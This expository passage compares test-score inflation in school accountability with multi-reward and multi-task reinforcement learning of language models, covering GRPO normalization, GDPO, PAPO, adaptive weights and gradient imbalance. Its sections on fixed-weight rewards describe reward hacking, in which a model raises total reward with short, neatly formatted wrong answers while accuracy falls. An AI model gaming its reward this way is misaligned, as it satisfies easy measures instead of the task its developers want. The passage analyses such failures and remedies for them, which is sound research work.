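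Comparisons with NAEP can't show how much security matters, because the two tests differed in both stakes and security. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, while outsiders ran NAEP. Separating the two factors would require a high-stakes test with strict outside supervision. If scores on that test showed no inflation, Phelps would be right. The 40-skill example suggests that some inflation would remain, since a teacher can prepare pupils for a predictable test without seeing the questions. Texas used new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, which it published.

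If penalties were the main cause of the gap, it should have narrowed after 2015, when Congress made federal law less demanding by dropping the 100% target. The gap was 0.068 standard deviations in 2009–11, 0.009 in 2011–13, 0.055 in 2017–19 and 0.049 in 2022–24, with no clear decline. This is a rough test, because schools still faced some consequences after 2015, and many states had recently introduced new tests, on which scores may rise quickly as teachers get to know them.

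### How much pupils really learned

An inflated gain can still contain some real learning. *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education*, a National Research Council committee report, uses mainly low-stakes tests to look for that learning and considers only studies with a suitable comparison group. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by the committee's chair, Michael Hout, and two colleagues, summarizes the results for 15 incentive programmes.

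Rewards and penalties for schools raised NAEP scores by about 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was largest in fourth-grade mathematics, the one comparison in which Texas had stood out. This figure combines 14 studies of state programmes from before No Child Left Behind with two studies of the law itself. (It happens to equal the two-year gap that Jacob and Ho found, but it measures the total effect of a policy on learning, while their figure measures how much faster state scores rose.)

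Other incentives had less effect on scores. High-school exit exams lowered graduation rates by about two percentage points and did not raise NAEP scores. Cash for pupils in New York City had an effect of about 0.01. Large bonuses for teachers in Nashville had an effect of only 0.04 even on the test that determined the bonuses, and that effect was not statistically significant.

On average, pupils in schools under pressure learned slightly more reading and mathematics than they otherwise would have, though less than the state tests indicated. Hout and colleagues point out that other successful reforms have done no better, but they consider the benefit small after three decades of effort.

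Reading and mathematics skills improved dramatically from the early 1990s until 2013 and have since declined, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds U-Shaped Recovery*. Harvard CEPR's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) reports that the researchers see two possible triggers, the fading of test-based accountability and the spread of social media. If the retreat from accountability did reduce real learning, then accountability had produced more than score inflation. But accountability faded at about the same time as social media spread, and Center for Assessment's *Making Sense of Achievement Trends* (2026) warns against simple explanations of the decline.

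### Tests that are harder to prepare for

Most proposed remedies try to make preparing for the test the same as teaching the subject. The Research Council's committee recommends sampling each subject broadly, changing content and formats continually, and using individual questions rarely and unpredictably. This resembles the secret pay formulas Ederer and colleagues studied, except that the uncertainty is about which skills will count. Klein and colleagues suggest computer-based tests that draw on banks of thousands of questions. They also suggest using one test for decisions about pupils and another, which outsiders would give to a sample of pupils, for decisions about schools.

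States have adopted little of this. Reardon and colleagues describe state tests between 2009 and 2024 as mostly using fixed sets of questions, though some tests adapt to the pupil. A practical obstacle is that states need to repeat some questions to compare scores from year to year, and the more questions they change, the harder the comparison becomes. When many states moved to new tests between 2013 and 2015, only about 17% of their trends remained comparable.

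In 2010, Koretz and the psychometrician Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, in which the state would build an audit into the high-stakes test by adding questions that cover the same standards in unfamiliar ways. Suppose a school's success rate rises from 50% to 70% on the usual questions but only from 50% to 55% on the unfamiliar ones. If other schools' results show that the two sets are still equally difficult for pupils who know the material, most of the school's gain is probably inflation. Different pupils can answer different audit questions, so the test needn't become much longer. Unlike NAEP, this method could produce a result for each school, and it would reduce the differences in content and effort that complicate comparisons between separate tests. The state would have to keep replacing the audit questions, because teachers would prepare pupils for them once they became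 familiar.

Koretz and colleagues have piloted the method on New York State's mathematics tests. A pilot can show whether audit questions detect inflation, but not whether teachers would broaden their lessons if they knew that such questions would count every year. Researchers need state officials' cooperation to study this, and Koretz said in 2008 that officials had often turned him and other scholars away. He wanted federal law to require independent evaluations of every state's accountability programme. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) also recommends targets that schools can reach, several measures instead of one, and a renewed role for professional judgement. Judgement could cover goals that tests leave out, such as whether pupils enjoy reading, but someone would then have to check that the judges were reliable.

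## Language models trained on several rewards added together

When a developer trains a language model on several rewards at once, we can calculate how much each reward influences the model, because arithmetic determines it rather than a choice like the one teachers and factory workers make about how to divide their effort.

Developers rarely want only a correct answer. They may also want the model to put its reasoning and its answer between set markers, so that software can find the answer, and to stay under a length limit, because long responses cost more to produce. As Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA describe in *GDPO* (2026), developers usually score each objective separately and then add the scores:

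total reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × format + w₃ × length

The weights w stay fixed throughout training. GRPO computes each response's advantage from its total reward, so the update does not distinguish which objectives the response met. All three objectives are checkable because a simple rule can score each one.

### How much influence each reward has

Equal weights don't give equal influence, because only differences within a group produce an update. If the rewards are statistically independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and

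share of the signal = weight² × variance of the reward / variance of the total.

A pass-or-fail reward earned with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also places GRPO's strongest signal there. Suppose a model follows the format half the time and solves 2% of its problems. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for format and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for correctness. With equal weights, correctness supplies 0.0196 / 0.2696, or about 7%, of the signal.

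This small share is also concentrated in a few groups. If every problem is equally hard, the chance that a group of eight responses contains no correct answer is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In those groups, only the format reward differs between responses, so the whole update trains the model on format.

However large its weight, correctness can't supply more than about 15% of the signal in this example. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when only format varies, the update is the same size whether format has a weight of 1 or 0.01. The weights matter only in the other 15% of groups.

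A second reward can be useful for the same reason. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity partly so that the model can still learn from a group of answers when all of them are right or all are wrong. The benefit depends on whether the behaviour that earns the second reward also helps with the first.

Rewards are often not independent. A response that hits the length limit is cut off before its closing marker, so it misses both the length reward and the format reward. If these two rewards always rose and fell together, they would act as one reward of double weight, with a variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Correctness's share would then fall from 7% to about 2%.

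The formula doesn't account for how reliable a score is. Suppose a verifier marks answers 0 or 1 and the model is right half the time, so the variance is 0.25. A judge model also scores style from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and so a variance of 4. The judge supplies 94% of the signal, even if its scores are random. Adding rewards can therefore move optimization pressure towards the least reliable measure if that measure has the widest scale.

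### A run in which total reward rose and accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on 10,000 mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

- correctness, 1 if the final answer matched the reference
- format, 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block
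- length, 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, falling steadily to 0 at the 3,000-token limit

The average total reward for Qwen3-4B, which had already had instruction training, rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had started to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers, each of which earns 2 points, the same as a correct answer of acceptable length in the wrong format.

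Once these answers are common, the model has trouble recovering. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% at 0.090. Training would have far fewer correct answers to reinforce at the lower accuracy.

The table shows average scores on three sets of competition problems, before and after training with these fixed weights.

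| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Qwen's accuracy fell in absolute terms, but DeepSeek-Math, a much weaker base model without instruction training, almost doubled its accuracy under the same reward weights. One plausible reason is that DeepSeek-Math often failed to finish or to state an answer, and the format and length rewards taught it to do both. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and short answers left it less room to work them out. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the easy objectives and correctness would then be complements in the weaker model and substitutes in the stronger one.

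A small share of the variance explains why an objective improves slowly. An objective gets worse only when the easy rewards favour behaviour that harms it. The clearest declines occurred when models that had relied on long responses were rewarded for short ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Before training, 86% of its responses to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, exceeded the limit. After training with the two rewards added together, its accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. On the MATH benchmark, where 26% of responses had exceeded the limit, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%.

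Adding a length reward is less likely to reduce accuracy in models that already write short answers. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with equally weighted rewards for correctness and length, each normalized separately. Before training, at most about 6% of the model's responses on any benchmark exceeded 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks after training.

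The algorithm may matter too. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the same three rewards, equally weighted, with PPO, an older method that compares each response with a learned prediction instead of with a group. The model finished at 54.3, close to where it started, and learned much less about format, reaching only 53.5. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference between PPO and GRPO.

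An exact rule scored every objective in the mathematics runs, and a program could check a final answer about as reliably as it could count tokens. Differences in measurability therefore can't explain why accuracy lost out to format and length. The model could meet the format and length objectives even on problems it couldn't solve, so they were easier to satisfy and were rewarded more often.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models using only rewards based on judgement. They added together, with equal weights, a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. All three scores rose. In Qwen3-4B, for example, helpfulness rose from 55 to 79 and correctness from 55 to 77. The three scores were highly correlated. The same reward model produced the final scores, so the gains may be partly inflated, but there was no sign that one objective held back progress on another.

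### When format was the rare reward

Objectives that are easy to measure are usually also rewarded often, but an experiment at Alibaba partly separates the two. In *SMOPD*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools. The accuracy reward ran from −3 to 3 and gave partial credit for the right tool name and the right parameters, so it differed between responses in most groups. The format reward was 1 or 0, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, earned it so rarely that in most groups every response got the same format score.

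Here, after training with equal weights, only 8.8% of the model's responses had the right format, even though each reward was normalized separately. When the researchers gave format nine times the weight of accuracy, this rose to 97.5%, and the accuracy score barely changed (1.77, against 1.76 with equal weights). So the format was not hard to learn, and learning it did not reduce accuracy. With equal weights, the model had received too little signal about format, which the researchers call a reward-density imbalance.

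A format check is about as reliable as a measure can be, so measurability can't explain this case either. The imbalance isn't inevitable, though, since the larger Qwen2.5-3B reached 97.5% with equal weights. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on tool calling with similar rewards, and it averaged 76% to 81% correct format over five runs, although on a different test. They noticed that some runs took much longer than others to learn the format. When well-formatted responses are rare at first, early luck could make a considerable difference.

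### Different achievements, the same advantage

Liu and colleagues identify a further problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose GRPO compares two responses, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces a response that achieved both objectives no more strongly than one that achieved only one.

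Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards. (A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't affect their proportions.)

| Total rewards of the two responses | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
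| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The paper gives 0.71 where this table has 1 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. The last row includes a pair in which one response is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted. Separate normalization doesn't help with that pair because the differences in correctness and formatting cancel out.

It helps more when correct answers are rare. Take a group of eight in which one response is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are neither:

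| Response | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format (1) | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Wrong, right format (4) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Neither (3) | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing them gives the correct answer no more advantage than the four neat wrong ones. Normalizing each reward separately gives it well over twice their advantage, because only one of the eight responses is correct, while four have the right format. But separate normalization can't create a correctness signal in groups without a correct answer. In the earlier example, where the model solved 2% of its problems, it raises correctness's share only from about 7% to about 13%.

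In the tool-calling runs, separate normalization raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. The researchers also tried the simpler change of adding the rewards first and not dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no response had the correct format. They attributed this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward differed by up to 6 points and the format reward by only 1, so without the division, groups that differed only in format produced much smaller updates than the rest.

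Normalizing each reward separately still reinforces the four wrong, well-formatted responses in the table, because their format advantage of 1 outweighs their correctness advantage of −0.38, for a total of 0.62. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this a priority inversion in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. Their method, PAPO, shrinks the total towards zero when the secondary reward contradicts the main one, so the 0.62 becomes approximately 0 before a final rescaling. After rescaling, a wrong answer can still have a positive advantage, but it is always lower than that of a correct answer in the same group.

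They trained the larger Qwen3-8B to answer correctly within 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 53.4 before training, 51.0 with the rewards added before normalization, 50.9 with GDPO and 59.9 with PAPO. So normalizing the rewards separately, which had helped in NVIDIA's runs, made no difference here. PAPO's largest gain over the untrained model was on AIME 2024, from 56.7 to 70.0, which amounts to four more of the 30 problems. PAPO also leaves the secondary reward at full strength when every answer in a group is wrong, so it wouldn't solve the problem of very rare correct answers.

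### Why raising the weight often failed

To make correctness count for more, Liu and colleagues kept its weight at 1 and reduced the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in tests with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and didn't consistently rise as the weight fell. The model clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was 0.25.

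One paper concludes that a model tends to maximize a much easier reward even when that reward has a lower weight, unless the difference in weights is large enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. GRPO's normalization partly explains this. Suppose a model is rewarded for correctness and length. On a problem that it always or never solves, only the length reward varies between responses, and dividing by the standard deviation restores that signal to full size even if its weight is small.

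Other experiments also suggest that moderate changes to the reward weights are not enough to restore accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues gave correctness twice the weight of each of the other rewards, Qwen3-4B's accuracy improved from 37.5% to 45.9% but remained ten points below its level before this training.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a model of about 30 billion parameters at the AI company Cohere. They rewarded correctness, conciseness and the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another language model. With the rewards weighted equally and normalized separately, average response length fell from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.559, and judged reasoning quality fell from 0.719 to about 0.64. Conciseness, which is easy to check and achieve, improved at the expense of correctness, which is checkable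 but harder to achieve, and reasoning quality, which only a judge could score.

Giving correctness 25 times the weight of the other rewards brought accuracy back to 0.700 and reasoning quality to 0.717. Responses still became shorter, at 13,300 tokens. So weighting can work, but the right ratio depends on how hard each objective is for the particular model, and developers may have to find it by trial and error.

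### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A developer can instead change the reward so that a response earns credit for being short only if it is also correct. This prevents a short wrong answer from scoring as much as a long correct one. With equal weights, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2.

When Liu and colleagues combined separate normalization with this rule, which gives the length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reached 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% for separate normalization alone. However, 12.3% of its responses exceeded the length limit instead of 0.2%, still far below the original 86%. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects under this rule.

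With the rewards added first, the same rule worked less well. Accuracy was 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses were too long.

The rule also discards information, because if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. In the example with 2% correct answers, this would happen in 85% of groups, from which the model would otherwise have learned format. The rule protects correctness, but a model that rarely succeeds would learn slowly and would hardly ever be rewarded for a format it might need to learn first. The rule therefore suits models that already solve a fair share of their problems.

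### Weights that change during training

Adaptive methods reduce the weight on a reward once the model has mostly learned to earn it. Wang, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is how much of the possible reward the model currently earns and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the model earns 95% of the format reward and 20% of the correctness reward, and γ is 1, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.80. Correctness then has 16 times the weight of format, although the developer started with equal weights.

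Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, gives more weight to a reward that shows signs of neglect: its average is lower than the others', its scores vary a lot, or it has stopped improving. With AMRP, Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 60.7, but its format score fell to 70.2 and its length score to 69.3, from about 94 each with fixed weights. On harder problems, the model wrote longer solutions and more often ran out of space before finishing. The unweighted average of the three scores is higher with fixed weights (75.4 against 66.8), so AMRP is an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two.

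The result also depends on the settings. Accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 across the settings the researchers tried, and the reported figure is the highest. The lowest is slightly below the untrained model's accuracy.

Both rules treat a low or unstable score as a sign that the model still has something to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may be far from its maximum even when the model can't improve it further. A noisy judge also produces scores that vary a lot, so AMRP could give such a judge more weight because it is unreliable.

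### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can also train one copy of the model on each reward and then combine the copies, which divides the work as Holmstrom and Milgrom advised employers to do.

Jang and colleagues trained one specialist model for correctness and reasoning quality and another for conciseness. The final model, the student, writes its own responses, and the method checks each one for correctness first, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. If the answer is wrong, or if it is correct but the reasoning is worse than in the student's other attempts, the student learns to imitate the first specialist's word choices. If the response passes those two checks but fails the third, the student learns from the conciseness specialist instead, and if it passes all three, the student doesn't change.

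The student reached an accuracy of 0.745, compared with the accuracy specialist's 0.744, and achieved about 47% of the conciseness specialist's improvement. When the researchers assigned specialists to responses at random, the student kept only 30% of the accuracy gain, so much of the benefit came from the order of priorities.

With four specialists, however, the student kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and in the correctness of its reasoning, but ended slightly worse than it started at verifying its work and reasoning efficiently, which were further down the list. A strict order of priorities can itself cause neglect, because a specialist low on the list corrects only the responses that have passed every earlier check.

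Wang, Bao and colleagues train a student model to imitate an equal mixture of the accuracy and format specialists at every word, while also training it on both rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter student had the right format 97.5% of the time, but the format specialist alone matched it on both format and accuracy. On API-Bank, a separate test of tool use, the student scored 87.1%, compared with 80.2% for the format specialist and 83.6% for GDPO.

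*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the specialists partly separate. A short learned prefix switches a single model between roles, one for each reward and one that represents bad responses. Each time the method chooses a word, it adds the predictions of the reward roles and subtracts those of the bad-response role, so a user can change the balance between objectives without retraining. In tool-calling runs, accuracy stayed nearly the same as the researchers added format and length rewards, whereas it dropped under GDPO. Computation and memory use grow with the number of roles, so three rewards need about four times as much of each for every word, even after training has finished.

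### How the remedies compare

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last row, the equal-weights result already includes separate normalization.

| Remedy | Study | Test | Before training | Equal weights | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalization | Liu and colleagues | AIME | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| The same, with length paid only for correct answers | Liu and colleagues | AIME | 55.4 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
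| Adaptive weights (AMRP) | Yuan and colleagues | Three mathematics sets | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Adaptive weights based on (1 − s)^γ | Wang, Chen and colleagues | Four mathematics sets | 47.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Specialists merged by priority | Jang and colleagues | Three competitions | 71.1 | 55.9 | 74.5 |

The rows can't be used to rank the remedies because they involve different models, tests and length limits. Most of each remedy's gain over equal weights is a recovery of accuracy lost under equal weights. The gains over the untrained model are between 2 and 5 points, except that separate normalization alone leaves accuracy below the untrained model's.

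The fourth row comes from the most careful comparison, because Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated their runs with different random seeds and tested several rival methods on the same model. GDPO scored 42.6 and four other adaptive methods scored between 39.5 and 47.4, all below the untrained model's 47.8. The researchers' own method scored 2.1 points above the untrained model, a gain about as large as the typical variation between its runs.

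Matching the untrained model's accuracy is still an achievement if the answers are much shorter. The untrained model averaged 2,212 tokens per response, and the model trained with adaptive weights averaged 856. The model trained with the rewards simply added averaged 834 but was right far less often.

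## Language models trained on several tasks at once

Developers also train a model on several tasks in one run, so a batch may contain programming problems, mathematics problems and questions about company accounts. Only the reward for a prompt's task scores the responses to it. Under GRPO, a reward that varies widely therefore can't outweigh the others, though it can when a developer adds several rewards for one response. But training on any of the tasks changes the same parameters, so it can still help or harm performance on the others.

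### What one training step does to each task

A task's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in the model. Each number shows how fast the expected reward on that task would rise if the parameter increased slightly. We can picture the list as an arrow that points in the direction of fastest improvement and is longer when the improvement is steeper. In plain joint training, the model takes a step along the average of the tasks' gradients:

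step = learning rate × average gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. If the step is small enough that the gradients hardly change along the way, then to first order

change in task i's reward ≈ learning rate × (gradient of task i · average gradient).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

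Suppose the gradient for simple arithmetic has length 5.7 and the gradient for harder mathematics has length 1. If they point the same way, their average has length 3.35, and harder mathematics improves by 1 × 3.35 × the learning rate. If they point in opposite directions, their average has length 2.35 and points in arithmetic's direction, so harder mathematics gets worse. The table gives the changes as multiples of the learning rate.

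| Directions of the gradients | Arithmetic | Harder mathematics | Harder mathematics if both gradients had length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 19.1 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Perpendicular | 16.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 13.4 | −2.35 | 0 |

Harder mathematics would improve by 1 if it were trained alone. Arithmetic's large gradient therefore helps it when the two tasks are complements, in the economists' sense, and hurts it when they are substitutes. Shrinking that gradient would prevent the decline in the last row but also remove most of the benefit in the first row.

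In the perpendicular case, harder mathematics improves half as fast as it would alone, only because it has half the batch. The long gradient can still slow it indirectly, since the developer has to choose a learning rate low enough for the steepest task. Developers also often cap the length of the combined gradient. A cap of 1 would shrink the combined step in this case to about a third of its size, so harder mathematics would gain 0.17 instead of 0.5.

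### Large gradients without large gains

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured these lengths at Meta. They used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two mixtures of tasks:

- programming problems, MATH problems, financial questions about tables and text (FinQA), and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers
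- simple arithmetic, MATH problems, and a harder set of mathematics problems called DeepScaleR

Each task was drawn with equal probability so that tasks with larger datasets would not get more training. A rule scored each response 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

Random noise makes the estimated gradient longer, on average, than the true gradient. The researchers therefore split each batch in two, estimated the gradient from each half, and took the inner product of the two estimates, which gives the right squared length on average. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the model's last attention block.

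The squared length of a task's gradient is the gradient's inner product with itself, so it measures how much the task contributes to its own improvement. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH. In the second mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the harder tasks, which makes the arithmetic gradient about 5.7 times as long, as in the example above.

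If nothing else differed, programming should have improved much faster than MATH. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing average reward shortly before and shortly after three points in training. Programming had some of the smallest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the smallest gains in a different mixture during the second half of training.

Their explanation starts from the shape of each task's reward. Suppose that near its best value, a task's reward falls by ½ × c × distance², where c describes how sharply the reward curves. The squared gradient is then 2c times the remaining room for improvement. If two tasks have equal room for improvement but c is 33 for the first and 1 for the second, their squared gradients differ by a factor of 33. With each task trained alone at a learning rate of 1/33, the first would reach its best value in one step, while the second would close only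 3% of the distance. A shrinking gradient within one task does suggest that there is less left to gain, but comparing gradients between tasks can mislead.

The researchers then tested whether favoring tasks with large gradients improves results. They sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger, while keeping every task's share at 10% or more. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

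| Model | First mixture, equal sampling | First mixture, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. Accuracy on Countdown fell in all three models, by 2 to 7.5 points. Some differences are small, and Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient length is a poor predictor of where more training will help. They didn't test the opposite policy of giving tasks with long gradients less influence.

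### What the imbalance does and doesn't explain

A response's contribution to the gradient is its advantage multiplied by how sensitive its probability is to the model's parameters. Larger advantages were associated with larger gradients within each task, but not across tasks. At similar advantages, FinQA produced much larger gradients than MATH. Differences in advantage therefore can't explain the imbalance between tasks, though they help explain how a single task's gradient changes during training.

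Neither accuracy nor prompt length explained the imbalance. Arithmetic was the easiest task in its mixture, but programming had the lowest final accuracy in the other mixture, at 49% for Qwen2.5-7B compared with 71% for MATH. FinQA had long prompts and large gradients, but arithmetic had the largest gradients in its group despite having the shortest prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks, which they can't yet explain.

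Every task had a rule-based verifier, the same reward scale and the same chance of selection. Large differences in optimization pressure can therefore arise among objectives that are all checkable. The study can't show whether an uncheckable task would have had a larger or smaller gradient. It is also more direct evidence that the updates were biased than that any task was neglected, since showing neglect would require comparing joint training with training on each task alone.

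In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) compared training Qwen3-4B-Thinking separately on mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing with training it on all four in equal shares.

| Task | Before training | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 |

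All three improved, but by one to four points less than when the model was trained on each alone, so they were relatively neglected. Creative writing, which a language model judged, scored slightly higher with joint training (87.0) than with separate training (86.2). These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The tasks also helped each other. Training on programming alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6, about 70% of the gain from training on mathematics.

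Ding and colleagues also found damage that the first-order formula does not predict. The gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly perpendicular throughout joint training, but when they trained a model on question answering after mathematics, its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9. A model at its best on mathematics has a mathematics gradient near zero, so the formula predicts almost no effect from any small step. Many small steps can still move the model far enough for the curvature to matter. A further stage of training on creative writing lowered the mathematics score to 57.7, and a short return to mathematics training raised it to 66.0.

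*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined consecutive steps on mathematics and chat. Alignment between the two gradients correlated only weakly with the damage to mathematics (−0.19). A measure of how far the second step reversed changes from the first correlated more strongly (0.40), although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

### Balancing the gradients

Researchers had met this problem in other kinds of neural networks. GradNorm, a method from 2018, changes the weight of each task during training. As *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) set out, it moves each gradient towards a target length:

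target length = average length across tasks × r^α.

Here r is larger for tasks that have improved more slowly, and α sets how strongly r affects the target. If α is 0, every task gets the same target. GradNorm can itself cause neglect. In an experiment in *Graph is a Substrate Across Data Modalities* (2026), GradNorm improved two tasks but lowered the score on a third by 2.93, because the third task had made fast early progress and ended up with almost no weight.

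PCGrad, from 2020, corrects the gradients' direction instead of their length. When two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each the part that points against the other. If the gradients of length 5.7 and 1 met at an angle of about 127 degrees, plain averaging would change the two rewards by 14.5 and −1.2 times the learning rate. PCGrad would change them by 10.4 and 0.3 times the learning rate, so the weaker task would improve instead of getting worse, but the stronger one would improve less. If the gradients were exactly opposite, PCGrad would remove both entirely and neither reward would change.

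In 2026 several groups tested such corrections on language models. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) report the clearest case of one task losing out to another. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both answer questions about images and draw them, on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In the larger version, the gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular, but the one for drawing was about 14 times longer. Training on questions alone raised the model's score by 0.26 on a six-point scale. Adding drawing with equal weight eliminated this gain, and balancing the gradients' lengths recovered only 0.01 to 0.04, within the margin of error.

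The drawing gradient was large mainly because the training method sums contributions from every token, and an image has 576 tokens while an answer has 30 to 100. Wu and colleagues averaged over tokens, so length should have mattered much less in their runs. Drawing supplied most of the update, yet it didn't improve under any method, even when the researchers trained it alone.

In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to balance training across nine checkable tasks involving long documents. They divided each advantage by the typical spread of rewards for its task, instead of the spread for its own prompt. This roughly halved the variation in average advantage between tasks. Combined with extra weight for successes on hard prompts, the change raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.2 to 63.0. Advantages don't determine gradient length across tasks, so the method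 may have left much of the imbalance in place. Adding 5,200 training examples, chosen mainly to address weaknesses in earlier versions, had a far larger effect, raising the average from 55.0 to 62.2 under ordinary GRPO.

Correcting the direction of gradients has produced larger gains, but less consistently. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied PCGrad separately to each part of the network, because two tasks may conflict in one layer and agree in another. When the models trained on mathematics and chat, this raised the overall average by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. When instruction following was added as a third task, the Llama model gained 5.3 points over plain mixing, but the Qwen model gained only 0.4.

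Lin and colleagues tested the same method on four tasks. It raised the average score from 43.0 to 45.6 in a model with 30 billion parameters, but lowered it from 35.1 to 32.7 in one with 8 billion. The smaller model's programming accuracy fell to 8.8%, half its level before training. That model averaged 37.0 with a simple penalty for drifting from the original model. Lin and colleagues' own method, which discourages training steps that reverse the previous one, averaged 37.4 in the smaller model and 48.2 in the larger one.

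Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, addressed a different source of imbalance, which is that some tasks have fewer prompts that are useful for training. A prompt is useful only if the model's responses to it get different scores. Suppose a developer gives two tasks equal weight by drawing 100 prompts from each. If 80 prompts from the first task and 20 from the second get identical scores for all their responses, the first task has 20 useful prompts and the second has 80. Ramesh and colleagues kept drawing prompts until each task had its intended share of useful ones, and gave more weight to tasks with low scores or slow progress.

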